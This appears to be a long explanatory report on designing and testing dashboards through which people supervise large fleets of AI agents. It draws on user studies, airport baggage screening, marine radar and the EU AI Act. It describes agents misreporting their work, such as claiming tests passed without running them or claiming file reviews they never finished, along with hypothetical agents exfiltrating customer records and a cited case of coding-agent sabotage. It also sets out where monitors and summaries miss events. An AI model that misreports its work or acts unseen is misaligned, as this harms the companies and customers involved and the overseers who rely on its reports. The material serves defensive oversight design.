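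For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used them to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
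| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price. People did different tasks with each kind of summary, so the tasks may explain some of the gap between 39% and 65%.

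The third study tested a new display with 12 new participants. The display added two lists to the usual trace: the requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and the agent's assumptions. Each entry linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the usual trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong.

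Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Usual trace | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
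| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, a small gain from 35. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Both extra correct judgements were therefore about right answers, and the new display did not help participants catch more errors overall. It may have helped them find errors faster, and it probably made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

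The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand from the trace, so the display showed a tick if the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which could have hidden a difference between the displays.

With only 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the time to identify a wrong answer includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The participants also checked one finished task at a time and knew that their job was to look for errors. A supervisor of 1,000 agents has far more to watch and far fewer errors to find, so the share missed could well be higher. At 230 seconds per answer, checking one answer an hour from every agent would also take 64 hours of work each hour.

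### Summaries of summaries

A language model can condense a long trace into a paragraph, then many paragraphs into one. ParallelPilot, for example, keeps the raw record of each session, a medium-length summary and a brief one. It is hard to predict what a model will leave out of a summary, whereas a mean loses information according to a known formula.

The following invented example starts with one action and ends with a summary of 1,000 agents.

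| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Log entry | Agent 418 copied 41,212 customer records to an outside server at 10:42 |
| One agent | Exported customer records and updated three sales reports |
| Ten agents | Updated sales reports and answered 212 enquiries |
| 100 agents | Sales and support work continued normally |
| 1,000 agents | All departments are on schedule |

Every line is arguably accurate, but the first summary omits the outside server, which was the main reason for concern. The model that writes the next summary therefore has no information suggesting that the export was unusual, and it omits the export.

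Space also runs out quickly. If each summary has room for five events, the 1,000 summaries of single agents hold 5,000 events, the summaries of ten agents hold 500, those of 100 agents hold 50, and the top summary holds 5. If the models chose events at random, an event in an agent's own summary would have a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the top summary.

A good model will choose much better than that. If it keeps an important event with probability q at each of four levels, the chance that the event reaches the top is

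q⁴

If each of four summary levels keeps 90% of important events, 66% reach the top summary. If each keeps 80%, 41% do. To keep 95% overall, each level would have to keep about 98.7%. These figures assume that the levels make mistakes independently. If the same model writes every summary, it may rate an event the same way each time, so an event that survives the first level is more likely to survive the rest, but one that the model wrongly leaves out at the first level is still lost. Writing the top summary directly from the log would avoid the losses in between, but the summary would still have room for only five of the hour's 200,000 actions.

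The evaluations of ParallelPilot, AgentGUI and Project Progress Desk did not measure how often a summary omitted something important. The closest evidence is the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants using the flowcharts correctly judged only 39% of wrong answers, although people, not AI models, wrote those summaries. Zhao and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 test in which leading language models found only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces. Newer models may do better, but a model that doesn't recognise an error is unlikely to mention it in a summary.

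Summaries can also repeat errors in the log. If the log records three items in a basket that holds two, a faithful summary will also give three, and so will every summary built from it. The only way to find this error is to check the basket.

Events that a display must never hide should bypass the summaries. If an agent sends records to an outside server, for example, software can copy the log entry straight to the supervisor's screen, including the number of records and the destination. The summaries can then describe ordinary work, where a missing detail matters less.

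### A screen for 1,000 agents

The cards in ParallelPilot work well for three agents, but they take up too much space for 1,000. If each card measures 300 by 120 pixels, 54 fit on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, and 1,000 agents need 19 screens. If each card carries a 12-word summary, reading them all takes about 50 minutes.

The company in the running example could instead use one screen with these panels.

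| Panel | Contents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Alarms and actions that need approval | Left, always visible |
| Agent grid | One small square for each agent | Top centre |
| Timeline | The last hour, with a strip for the last 24 hours | Below the grid |
| Rates and costs | Error rates by group and the most unusual bills | Top right |
| Changes | What has happened since the supervisor last looked | Below the rates |
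| Detail | The evidence about one agent | Opens over the two panels on the right |
| Written summary | An overview of ordinary work | Bottom, closed until needed |
| Status line | Faults, delays and filters in the dashboard itself | Along the bottom edge |

This design has not been tested. It combines features of the three prototypes with the remedies from earlier sections, and the numbers below show where it would start to work less well.

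### The queue

The top item in the queue should be the one with the least time left to act. Suppose three payments to unknown accounts arrive at 10:40, and the bank can stop any of them until 11:10. At 10:42, an agent starts copying customer records, and the supervisor has five minutes to stop it. If each item takes three minutes and the supervisor works in order of arrival, they reach the copying at 10:49, two minutes too late. If they turn to the copying after the first payment, they reach it at 10:43. An alarm that interrupts their review of that payment would save another minute.

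Each row in the queue should show the agent, the action, the amount or destination, and the time left. The description of the action should come from the system that carried it out, such as the payment system, rather than from the agent's own report. Each row should also have buttons to stop the agent and open the evidence. If the queue is too long for the panel, a line at the bottom should give the number of hidden items and their earliest deadline.

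Ordinary questions and completion notices should not go to the supervisor. If each of 1,000 agents asks one question in an eight-hour day, the supervisor gets 125 questions an hour, or one every 29 seconds. At 12 actions per task, the agents also finish about 16,700 tasks an hour. The questions can go to the people who assigned the tasks, and the dashboard can show a count of finished tasks.

### The grid and the timeline

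A grid of 40 by 25 squares, each 20 pixels wide, takes up 800 by 500 pixels. Most squares should be grey, with a bright outline around any agent in the queue. Each agent should keep the same position, next to others that do similar work, so that a fault in one group appears as a patch. Squares this small have no room for text, but the supervisor can select one to open the detail panel.

The grid also needs a separate mark for agents that have gone silent. In the example, each agent acts every 18 seconds on average. If the gaps between actions follow an exponential distribution, about one in 22,000 lasts longer than three minutes. With 200,000 gaps an hour, a three-minute limit would produce about nine false marks an hour, while a five-minute limit would produce one every three or four days. Real agents may have to wait for a slow program, so each one should send a regular signal that shows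 it is still running.

In the 800-pixel-wide timeline below the grid, each column of pixels covers 4.5 seconds, or about 250 actions. The timeline should plot the highest and lowest values in each column, with separate lines for payments, deletions and records sent outside the company. The strip for the last 24 hours is for spotting slow changes.

### Rates, costs and changes

The rates panel should show the error rate for each group of agents and the number of actions used to calculate it, listing first the groups whose rates have changed most from their usual level.

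The cost panel should first list the agents whose spending is furthest above their usual level, since one agent caught in a loop barely changes the total. It should also show how long the remaining budget will last. If 1,000 agents each cost $2 an hour and $6,000 is left, they will all stop in three hours unless someone adds money.

The changes panel records listed events, silent agents and planned actions that nobody has confirmed. It should also record changes to the agents, such as new instructions. If a group's error rate rises ten minutes after its instructions change, the supervisor can see both in adjacent panels.

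### The evidence about one agent

When the supervisor opens an agent, the detail panel should show that agent's instructions, requirements, assumptions, and recent actions. It should separate what the agent has reported from what another system has confirmed. For the pizza order, the panel would show "three items" from the agent's log beside "two items" from the restaurant's basket, and highlight the difference.

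A requirement should get a green tick only if an independent record supports it. Otherwise, the panel can label it "reported by agent" in a fainter colour. This borrows the distinction between dark and light bars in Project Progress Desk, and it may prevent some of the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. However, many claims have no independent record. For example, an agent may report that it read every review of a hotel, and the supervisor can check this only by reading the trace. A panel with few ticks will therefore take longer to use.

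In the third study, identifying a wrong answer with the new display took 230 seconds. If checking an agent takes that long, six alarms an hour take up 23 minutes, and a supervisor who should be busy no more than 70% of the time could handle about 11 alarms an hour. The company can use this figure to set its alarm threshold, although some alarms will take much longer to check than a trace of a single web task.

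The panel should also give the reason for the alarm and require a decision. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 programmers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### The written summary and the status line

The written summary should stay closed while urgent items are in the queue. It should show when the model wrote it and how many agents and actions it covers. Each sentence should link to the actions behind it so the supervisor can check its accuracy. The links don't show what the summary left out, so no alarm should depend on it.

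The status line shows the state of the dashboard itself, for example "987 of 1,000 agents reporting, log delay 90 seconds, one filter on". With that delay, a supervisor who would otherwise have five minutes to stop an agent from copying records has three and a half minutes.

### Three harmful actions

Suppose agent 418 starts copying customer records to an outside server at 10:42. A rule that checks network records puts the copying at the top of the queue, with the time left to act. An outline appears around the agent's square, and the line for records sent outside the company jumps. The overall error rate doesn't change, and the written summary still lists every department as on schedule. The supervisor opens the detail panel, sees that the agent's instructions mention only a sales report, and stops the agent.

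Suppose an agent refunds $5,000 instead of $50 but records $50 in its log. A dashboard that reads only the agents' logs shows an ordinary refund. If it also reads the payment system's records, it can show the mismatch. But if the agent misreads the customer's order, refunds $5,000 and logs $5,000, the two records agree. To raise an alarm, the dashboard then has to check the refund against the order or a refund limit.

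A third agent emails a customer and wrongly says that their insurance covers a dangerous activity. The mail system confirms that it sent the message, the cost is normal and the agent reports success. Unless a detector flags the mistake in the text, the agent's square stays grey, even if every panel is working correctly.

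## Testing whether the display shows what matters

A company can find out what its dashboard hides by staging harmless copies of harmful actions and counting how many its supervisors catch in time. In the example with 1,000 AI agents, the testers start from the list of events the display must never hide, such as a payment to an unknown account or customer records being copied to an outside server.

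### How to run the test

1. Prepare many versions of each listed event, with different agents, amounts and times of day, and set a deadline for each. Fifty-nine identical payments would test only one payment.
2. Choose at least two levels of load, such as an ordinary hour and the busiest hour of the past month, with all their false alarms and routine questions.
3. Add the events at times the supervisors cannot predict. A new display can replay recorded hours in a simulator, and a working one can receive seeded events among the real ones.
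4. Have the supervisors do their whole job, with the usual number of agents and the usual interruptions.
5. For each event, record either the stage at which it disappeared or the time until the supervisor took the right action. Also count the harmless actions that supervisors stopped by mistake.
6. Repair the weakest stage and repeat the test with new events.

Testers should seed events as early in the chain as they safely can. If they write a row straight into the dashboard's database, they skip the logs that might fail to record a real event. A test agent can instead copy invented customer records to an outside server that the company controls. During a live test, someone outside the control room should know about each seeded event and be ready to withdraw it if a real emergency occurs.

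To find the stage at which an event was lost, testers save the log, the list of alarms and a screenshot, and check which of them contain the event. If all three do, they ask whether the supervisor overlooked the event or dismissed it.

Average detection times can be misleading because they leave out missed events. Suppose supervisors catch 10 of 20 events with an old display, after one minute on average, and all 20 with a new one, after three minutes on average. The new display looks three times slower, but it is clearly better if all 20 detections come within a five-minute deadline. The main result should therefore be the share of events caught before their deadlines.

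### How many events to seed

If supervisors catch each event with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they catch all n is

pⁿ

A display with a true detection rate of 95% has a 5.1% chance of producing 58 hits out of 58 and a 4.8% chance of producing 59 out of 59. A display with a lower rate would therefore produce 59 out of 59 less than one time in 20, so testers who get that result can claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To claim 99% with the same confidence, they would need 299 hits out of 299.

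The claim holds only for the kind of event and the load that the testers used. If the company wants the same assurance for three severity classes at two load levels, it needs six groups of 59, or 354 events. At one seeded event an hour, that takes about 44 eight-hour shifts.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good displays. The table shows three versions of the test that each support the 95% claim, and how often a display with a true detection rate of 99% would pass each one.

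| Events in each group | Misses allowed in each group | Chance of passing one group | Chance of passing all six | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 3% | 354 |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 20% | 558 |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 44% | 744 |

The testers have to choose a version of the test before they start. If they plan for 59 events but extend the test to 93 after seeing one miss, a display with a true rate of 95% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

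Combining the groups can hide a failure. If supervisors miss 12 of the 354 events, the overall detection rate is 96.6%. But if all 12 were severe events at high load, the rate for that group is only 80%.

The formula also assumes independent results, and events that the same person handles are not fully independent. Suppose six supervisors each catch all ten of their events, and results for the same supervisor have a correlation of 0.05. By a common approximation, the 60 events are worth only

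60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 41

independent ones, which support a rate of about 93%. Using more supervisors, with fewer events each, reduces this loss.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have seeded events for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection (TIP). When a security screener presses a button to report a suspicious object, the machine immediately shows whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the image again without the projection. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

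The idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who mentioned radar monitors.

The largest body of evidence here comes from one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bag scans.

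The researchers first examined how many projections it takes to compare screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average detection rate was below 90%. That is enough to compare groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

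If a test has a reliability of r, making it k times as long gives

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 projections and 0.9 required 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728. Detection rates had risen so far that most screeners' scores were close together near the top. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the pictures, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

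The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their baggage. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for projections. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would take a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores can therefore help identify stronger and weaker screeners, but a screener who finds 90% of projections will probably find a smaller share of real threats.

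Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without projections, so their results support using TIP to measure detection but do not show that it improves detection. They also lacked usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score. A test of supervisors should therefore count the harmless actions they stop.

Another weakness is that projected images can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method, and they cite an earlier survey in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images to look unrealistic. Seeded events on a dashboard could have the same fault, for example if every test payment came from a newly created agent.

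### Does seeding make the task too easy?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test that adds targets may overestimate how many real ones supervisors catch. The earlier model of a supervisor judging alarms gives a rough estimate of this error. With about six alarms an hour, of which one is real, the model predicts that the supervisor will wrongly dismiss 17% of the real ones. Adding one seeded event an hour raises the share of harmful items from 16% to 28% and lowers the predicted dismissal rate to 12%, but the rate returns to 17% once the test ends.

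One reply is to keep seeding permanently. The test and working conditions are then the same, and the supervisor should also catch more real events. This is one reason airports use TIP. On the dashboard, an extra alarm that takes 230 seconds to check would use about 6% of the supervisor's time.

The benefit depends on supervisors not being able to tell seeded events from real ones. The dashboard should also wait until supervisors have responded before revealing that an event was seeded, or they may learn to hold off until it does. Even so, Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it projected no threat. A supervisor could likewise assume that an alarm is false because it is not a test. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

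A company that does not want to seed events permanently can instead measure how much the seeding rate affects detection, by adding one event an hour in some weeks and one a day in others. If supervisors catch a smaller share of events in the quieter weeks, the result from the hourly weeks overstates detection in normal work. But at one event a day, a single group of 59 events takes 59 working days to collect, so the company may have to accept a less certain estimate.

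### Freezing the screen

Seeded events test whether supervisors catch particular problems, but not how well they understand the rest of the situation. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure this understanding. The tester stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the supervisor about the situation. The simulation then continues, and the tester compares the answers with what was true when it stopped.

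The questions cover what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the 1,000 agents, a tester might ask how many have gone silent, which group's errors have a common cause, and which item in the queue will reach its deadline first.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and 38 measurement tools. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for methods that question people during a task, especially SAGAT, but also found concerns about their practicality. An older review, *Situation awareness measurement* by Salmon et al., concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for military command systems.

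Random freezes are likely to miss brief events. With four freezes in an hour, the chance that at least one falls within a given event is about 29% if the event lasts five minutes and about 0.6% if it lasts five seconds. The tester can place some freezes just after seeded events, but needs others at random times so that a freeze does not reveal that something has happened.

SAGAT also tests memory. A supervisor who doesn't remember how many agents are silent might be able to find the number in two seconds, but gets no credit for that because the screen is blank. The questions can teach people what to watch for during the rest of the test. Because the method stops the work, a company can use it in a simulator but not with live agents.

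A good SAGAT score does not guarantee a good response. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. In the drone-swarm comparison by Roundtree and colleagues, people with the group display answered far more questions correctly but chose sites of nearly the same quality. Evaluators can use SAGAT to help explain why supervisors miss seeded events, but they still need to count how many events supervisors catch.

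### Test targets for marine radar

Marine radar has a clearer standard. The IMO standard lists targets and the distance at which a radar must show each one, with the success and false-alarm rates described earlier. These are some of the required distances, in nautical miles, for an antenna 15 metres above the sea and no clutter.

| Target | X-band radar | S-band radar |
|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 11 | 11 |
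| Ship over 500 gross tonnage | 8 | 8 |
| Small vessel with a standard radar reflector | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Typical navigation buoy | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 10-metre vessel without a reflector | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The manufacturer has to meet these distances with the smallest antenna it supplies. The radar must also show a buoy at every distance from 40 metres to one nautical mile with no control changed except the range scale. The standard's test of how well the radar separates targets uses two small objects, either 40 metres apart on the same bearing or 2.5 degrees apart at the same distance.

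One long-standing test is whether a display shows specified targets at required distances. IMO's *Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (1981) required a radar to show a 5,000-ton ship at 7 miles, a 10-metre vessel at 3 miles, and a buoy with an effective reflecting area of about 10 square metres at 2 miles. The current standard requires an X-band radar to show a buoy with the same reflecting area at 4.9 miles.

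Meeting the standard does not ensure that an officer has enough time. A 10-metre boat that first appears at 3.4 miles, closing at 40 knots, arrives in about five minutes. The system may take three of those minutes to show the boat's predicted motion, which leaves the officer about two.

The standard sets no fixed detection distances for rain and waves, but the manual must state how much detection worsens in light and heavy rain, in smooth and rough seas (sea states 2 and 5), and in combinations of these. The tests must measure when a benchmark target first appears. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2013) gives the test methods and required results.

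A radar can also deteriorate after it passes these tests. The IMO standard therefore requires a way to detect, during operation, a significant drop in performance from the calibrated level recorded at installation. When no targets are in sight, the radar must also indicate that it is working at its best, because an empty picture could mean either an empty sea or a weak receiver.

A dashboard could have a similar check, with software sending a test event through the logs and filters every ten minutes, measuring how long it takes to reach the screen, and comparing that time with the delay at installation. This would reveal a broken connection much sooner than a yearly test. But like the radar tests and the minimum AIS target capacity, it concerns only the equipment, so someone still has to test whether the supervisor notices what appears.

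### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including some used to choose job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The article lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

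- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article allows some exceptions, for example in law enforcement.

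Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

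The article sets no detection rate, time limit, number of agents per person or method of testing. A company could therefore argue that its supervisors are able to detect anomalies because the information is somewhere on the screen, and a regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if supervisors usually miss that information.

A technical standard may eventually give more detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested standards on human oversight and other requirements. If the EU officially lists such a standard, it will presume that systems following the standard meet the corresponding legal requirements. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft on human oversight, was open for comment until 7 October 2026. The scope in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* includes requirements and guidance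 but is not specific to any sector. A single detection rate is unlikely to suit every sector, so companies will probably still have to set their own.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for those systems.

### A short audit

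An auditor can use the following list to check a working dashboard. The right-hand column gives the sign that an item has failed.

| Item to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| List of events that the display must never hide | A real incident involves a harmful event that nobody had listed |
| Logs | A test agent acts, but the log has no record of it |
| Thresholds | Lowering a threshold for an hour reveals listed events that had raised no alarm |
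| Scale and aggregates | Pictures of the screen with and without a seeded event look the same |
| Filters and dimming | A hidden or faint item becomes clearly visible only after its deadline |
| Record of changes | A supervisor returning from a break cannot find a seeded change |
| Alarms | Supervisors dismiss seeded events without opening the evidence |
| Number of agents per supervisor | Supervisors catch events in time at ordinary load but not at high load |
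| Stop button | The agent takes further actions after the supervisor presses it |
| Status line | Testers disconnect a data source, and the screen still shows it as working |
| Seeded events | Supervisors catch far more seeded events than covert ones |

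## Where the comparison between ship radar and AI-agent dashboards holds

Most of the remedies described so far come from ships, refineries and airports, so their value for AI agents depends on how similar the two kinds of supervision are. Several writers have made similar comparisons. Foster links the oversight of agents to alarm management and supervisory control in other fields. Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, compares overseeing agents to working in a control room and to playing real-time strategy games, in which a player commands many units and zooms in on those that need attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers the closest comparison to radar. It applies a general framework for overseeing AI to air traffic control, where monitoring software checks an AI system's predictions against the aircraft movements recorded by radar and data links.

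These are arguments and descriptions, not experiments. The comparison with ship radar is also inferred from how the two kinds of system work, and nobody has confirmed it by testing both kinds of screen together.

### What carries over

Wide views hide small items on both ship radar and AI-agent dashboards. Zooming out on a radar has a predictable effect, but a language model's summary can leave out whole events, as the electronic chart left out a reef.

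Designers of ship radar and AI-agent dashboards also have to trade misses against false alarms, but radar thresholds don't apply to dashboards. Radar engineers can calculate a threshold from a model of receiver noise, while a company has to measure how its own agents behave.

The evidence that people trust a screen that shows no problems is weaker. On the USS Fitzgerald, a sailor scanned a cluttered radar, saw nothing and did not check another screen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory rather than a count of missed failures.

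Adomaitis suggests that when nothing seems to need attention, people should be free to do more valuable work. This makes sense only if a quiet screen means little is wrong. In the running example, the detector set to about six alarms an hour misses 53% of harmful actions. If harmful actions occur independently, an hour with no alarms still has a 65% chance of containing at least one harmful action.

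### Danger without a course and speed

A radar can calculate danger from movement alone. Let r be another ship's position relative to the officer's own ship, and v its relative velocity. If neither ship turns or changes speed, the time until they are closest is

t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

and the distance between them at that time is |r + v × t|. Suppose the other ship is 6 miles ahead and 1 mile to the right, and the distance ahead is shrinking at 30 knots. Then r = (1, 6), v = (0, −30) and t = 180 ÷ 900 = 0.2 hours. The ships will pass 1 mile apart in 12 minutes. The calculation doesn't require the other ship's cargo, owner or purpose.

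Most software actions have no equivalent. Copying 41,212 customer records to an outside server could be a theft or a routine backup, depending on whether the agent had permission, and the log entry might be identical in both cases. Foster separates capability from authority, since an agent that can delete a database is not authorised to do so in pursuit of every goal. The dashboard therefore needs a record of what the agent was allowed to do, and a person or program has to interpret it.

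Some harms build up at a measurable rate. If an agent has copied 20,000 of 100,000 records and is copying 400 a second, it will finish in 200 seconds. A dashboard can make the same calculation for spending, but it can't predict a single wrong payment this way.

A more serious objection to the comparison is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. Designers can list most of the dangerous situations for a ship, because a ship can do little more than turn or change speed. Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate judgement as well as action, because the agent decides how to pursue its goal. Foster similarly distinguishes systems that carry out a fixed policy from agents that work out a course of action as they go.

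A partial answer is to list outcomes instead of methods. An agent may find a new way to send money out of the company, but the money still leaves an account. Listing outcomes doesn't help when the harm is in what an agent says, such as when it gives a customer false information about their insurance.

### Seconds instead of minutes

The officer on the Fitzgerald's bridge detected ships ahead about 22 minutes before the collision, but an AI agent might copy a customer table in five seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people will struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of the agents' actions may be impossible to reverse.

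Unlike a ship's officer, however, a company can make an agent wait before it acts. Foster recommends enforcing important limits through a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, so that forbidden actions cannot run even if the agent proposes them.

A company can't hold every action until someone checks it. If agents make 200 large payments an hour and each takes 230 seconds to check, checking them would keep about 13 people constantly busy. The difference in speed therefore matters most for actions that happen too often for the company to hold them all and that finish before anyone can stop them.

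### Self-reports and independent records

Radar detects a ship whether or not its crew cooperates, while AIS relays the ship's own report. *AIS Assisted Collisions*, by the ship insurer West P&I, warns that AIS information depends on other equipment and on what users enter, so officers have to cross-check it.

Reports can be unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. A draft submission to the IMO in the Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/MSC 111 (London, 13-22 May 2026)* (2026) examined 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam. Only 37% of the ships gave the port's standard code as their AIS destination, and the others used more than 30 different identifiers.

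An agent's status card is mostly like AIS. The closest equivalents for each kind of record are as follows.

| Record of a ship | Equivalent for an AI agent | Source of the agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Destination that the crew types into AIS | "Task finished" on a status card | The agent |
| Position that AIS takes from the ship's instruments | Log of the agent's tool calls | The software that runs the agent |
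| Radar echo | Bank's record of a payment | A separate system |

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports from 5,115 sessions with logs of the agents' tool calls (the instructions an agent sends to other programs, for example to edit a file). On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the logged actions.

That figure mostly reflects the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one action, so a report of that length could cover no more than 7% of such a session. Some individual claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had not run any. The study can't show how common false claims are, because the language model that judged many of the claims was too lenient. It accepted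 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while the researchers, judging the same claims by hand, accepted 36%.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates don't apply to all work, because the researchers designed the five tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

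A log of tool calls would reveal an unopened file, but it doesn't show whether an action worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. The agent had made the change, so only a check of the page would have revealed the problem, just as only the restaurant's basket showed that an item was missing.

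The best equivalent of a radar echo is a record from the system that the agent's action affects. Agents can influence what their supervisors see, which is a reason to keep such records outside the agents' control. But a radar can detect any ship that returns a strong enough echo, while a company can use an independent software record only if another system keeps one and the company has access to it.

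An independent record also has gaps. The traffic centre's radar showed the Helge Ingstad's echo but not the ship's name, and a bank's record shows a payment but not the reason for it. A dashboard therefore needs both the independent record and the agent's own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest marking any result the agent claims but no logged action has verified.

### Agents that fail together

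Ships have different crews and builders, although fog can affect many of them at once. A company's 1,000 agents may all use the same language model and make the same mistake on the same day.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 test missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each agent fails on 10% of missions, both would fail on 1% if their failures were independent, but on 9.5% with this much overlap. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

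*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents the same approximation used earlier to estimate that 60 seeded events were worth about 41 independent ones. The errors of copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.7, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones, and 1,000 agents would be worth hardly more. These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the errors of agents doing varied office work may be much less correlated. But even a correlation of 0.01 matters in a group of 1,000, as the earlier calculation for the mean showed.

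Shared failures also make losses harder to absorb. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a firm would have to set aside against its agents' mistakes. In its model, a firm with 256 agents must set aside $153 per agent if the agents are independent and $782 per agent if they share a base model.

On a dashboard, shared failures can produce too many harmful actions at once for a supervisor to check, even when the average rate is manageable. An average of two an hour could mean 100 in one hour and none in the next 49. At 230 seconds each, checking those 100 would take more than six hours. An alarm that compares agents with one another may also fail to go off when they all go wrong in the same way, so the dashboard needs some fixed limits too. One advantage of a shared failure for the supervisor is that it moves the average,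 and a single command to pause the whole group may stop it.

Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of a chain of agents in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A display that tracks each agent separately, as radar tracks ships, would show several problems but not their common source.

### Records that can be searched

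Investigators can find events that the supervisor missed more easily with software than with radar, because a company can keep its full logs, while a recording of a radar screen lacks the echoes that the gain control removed. After finding one fraudulent payment, the company can search the past month's 144 million actions for similar payments.

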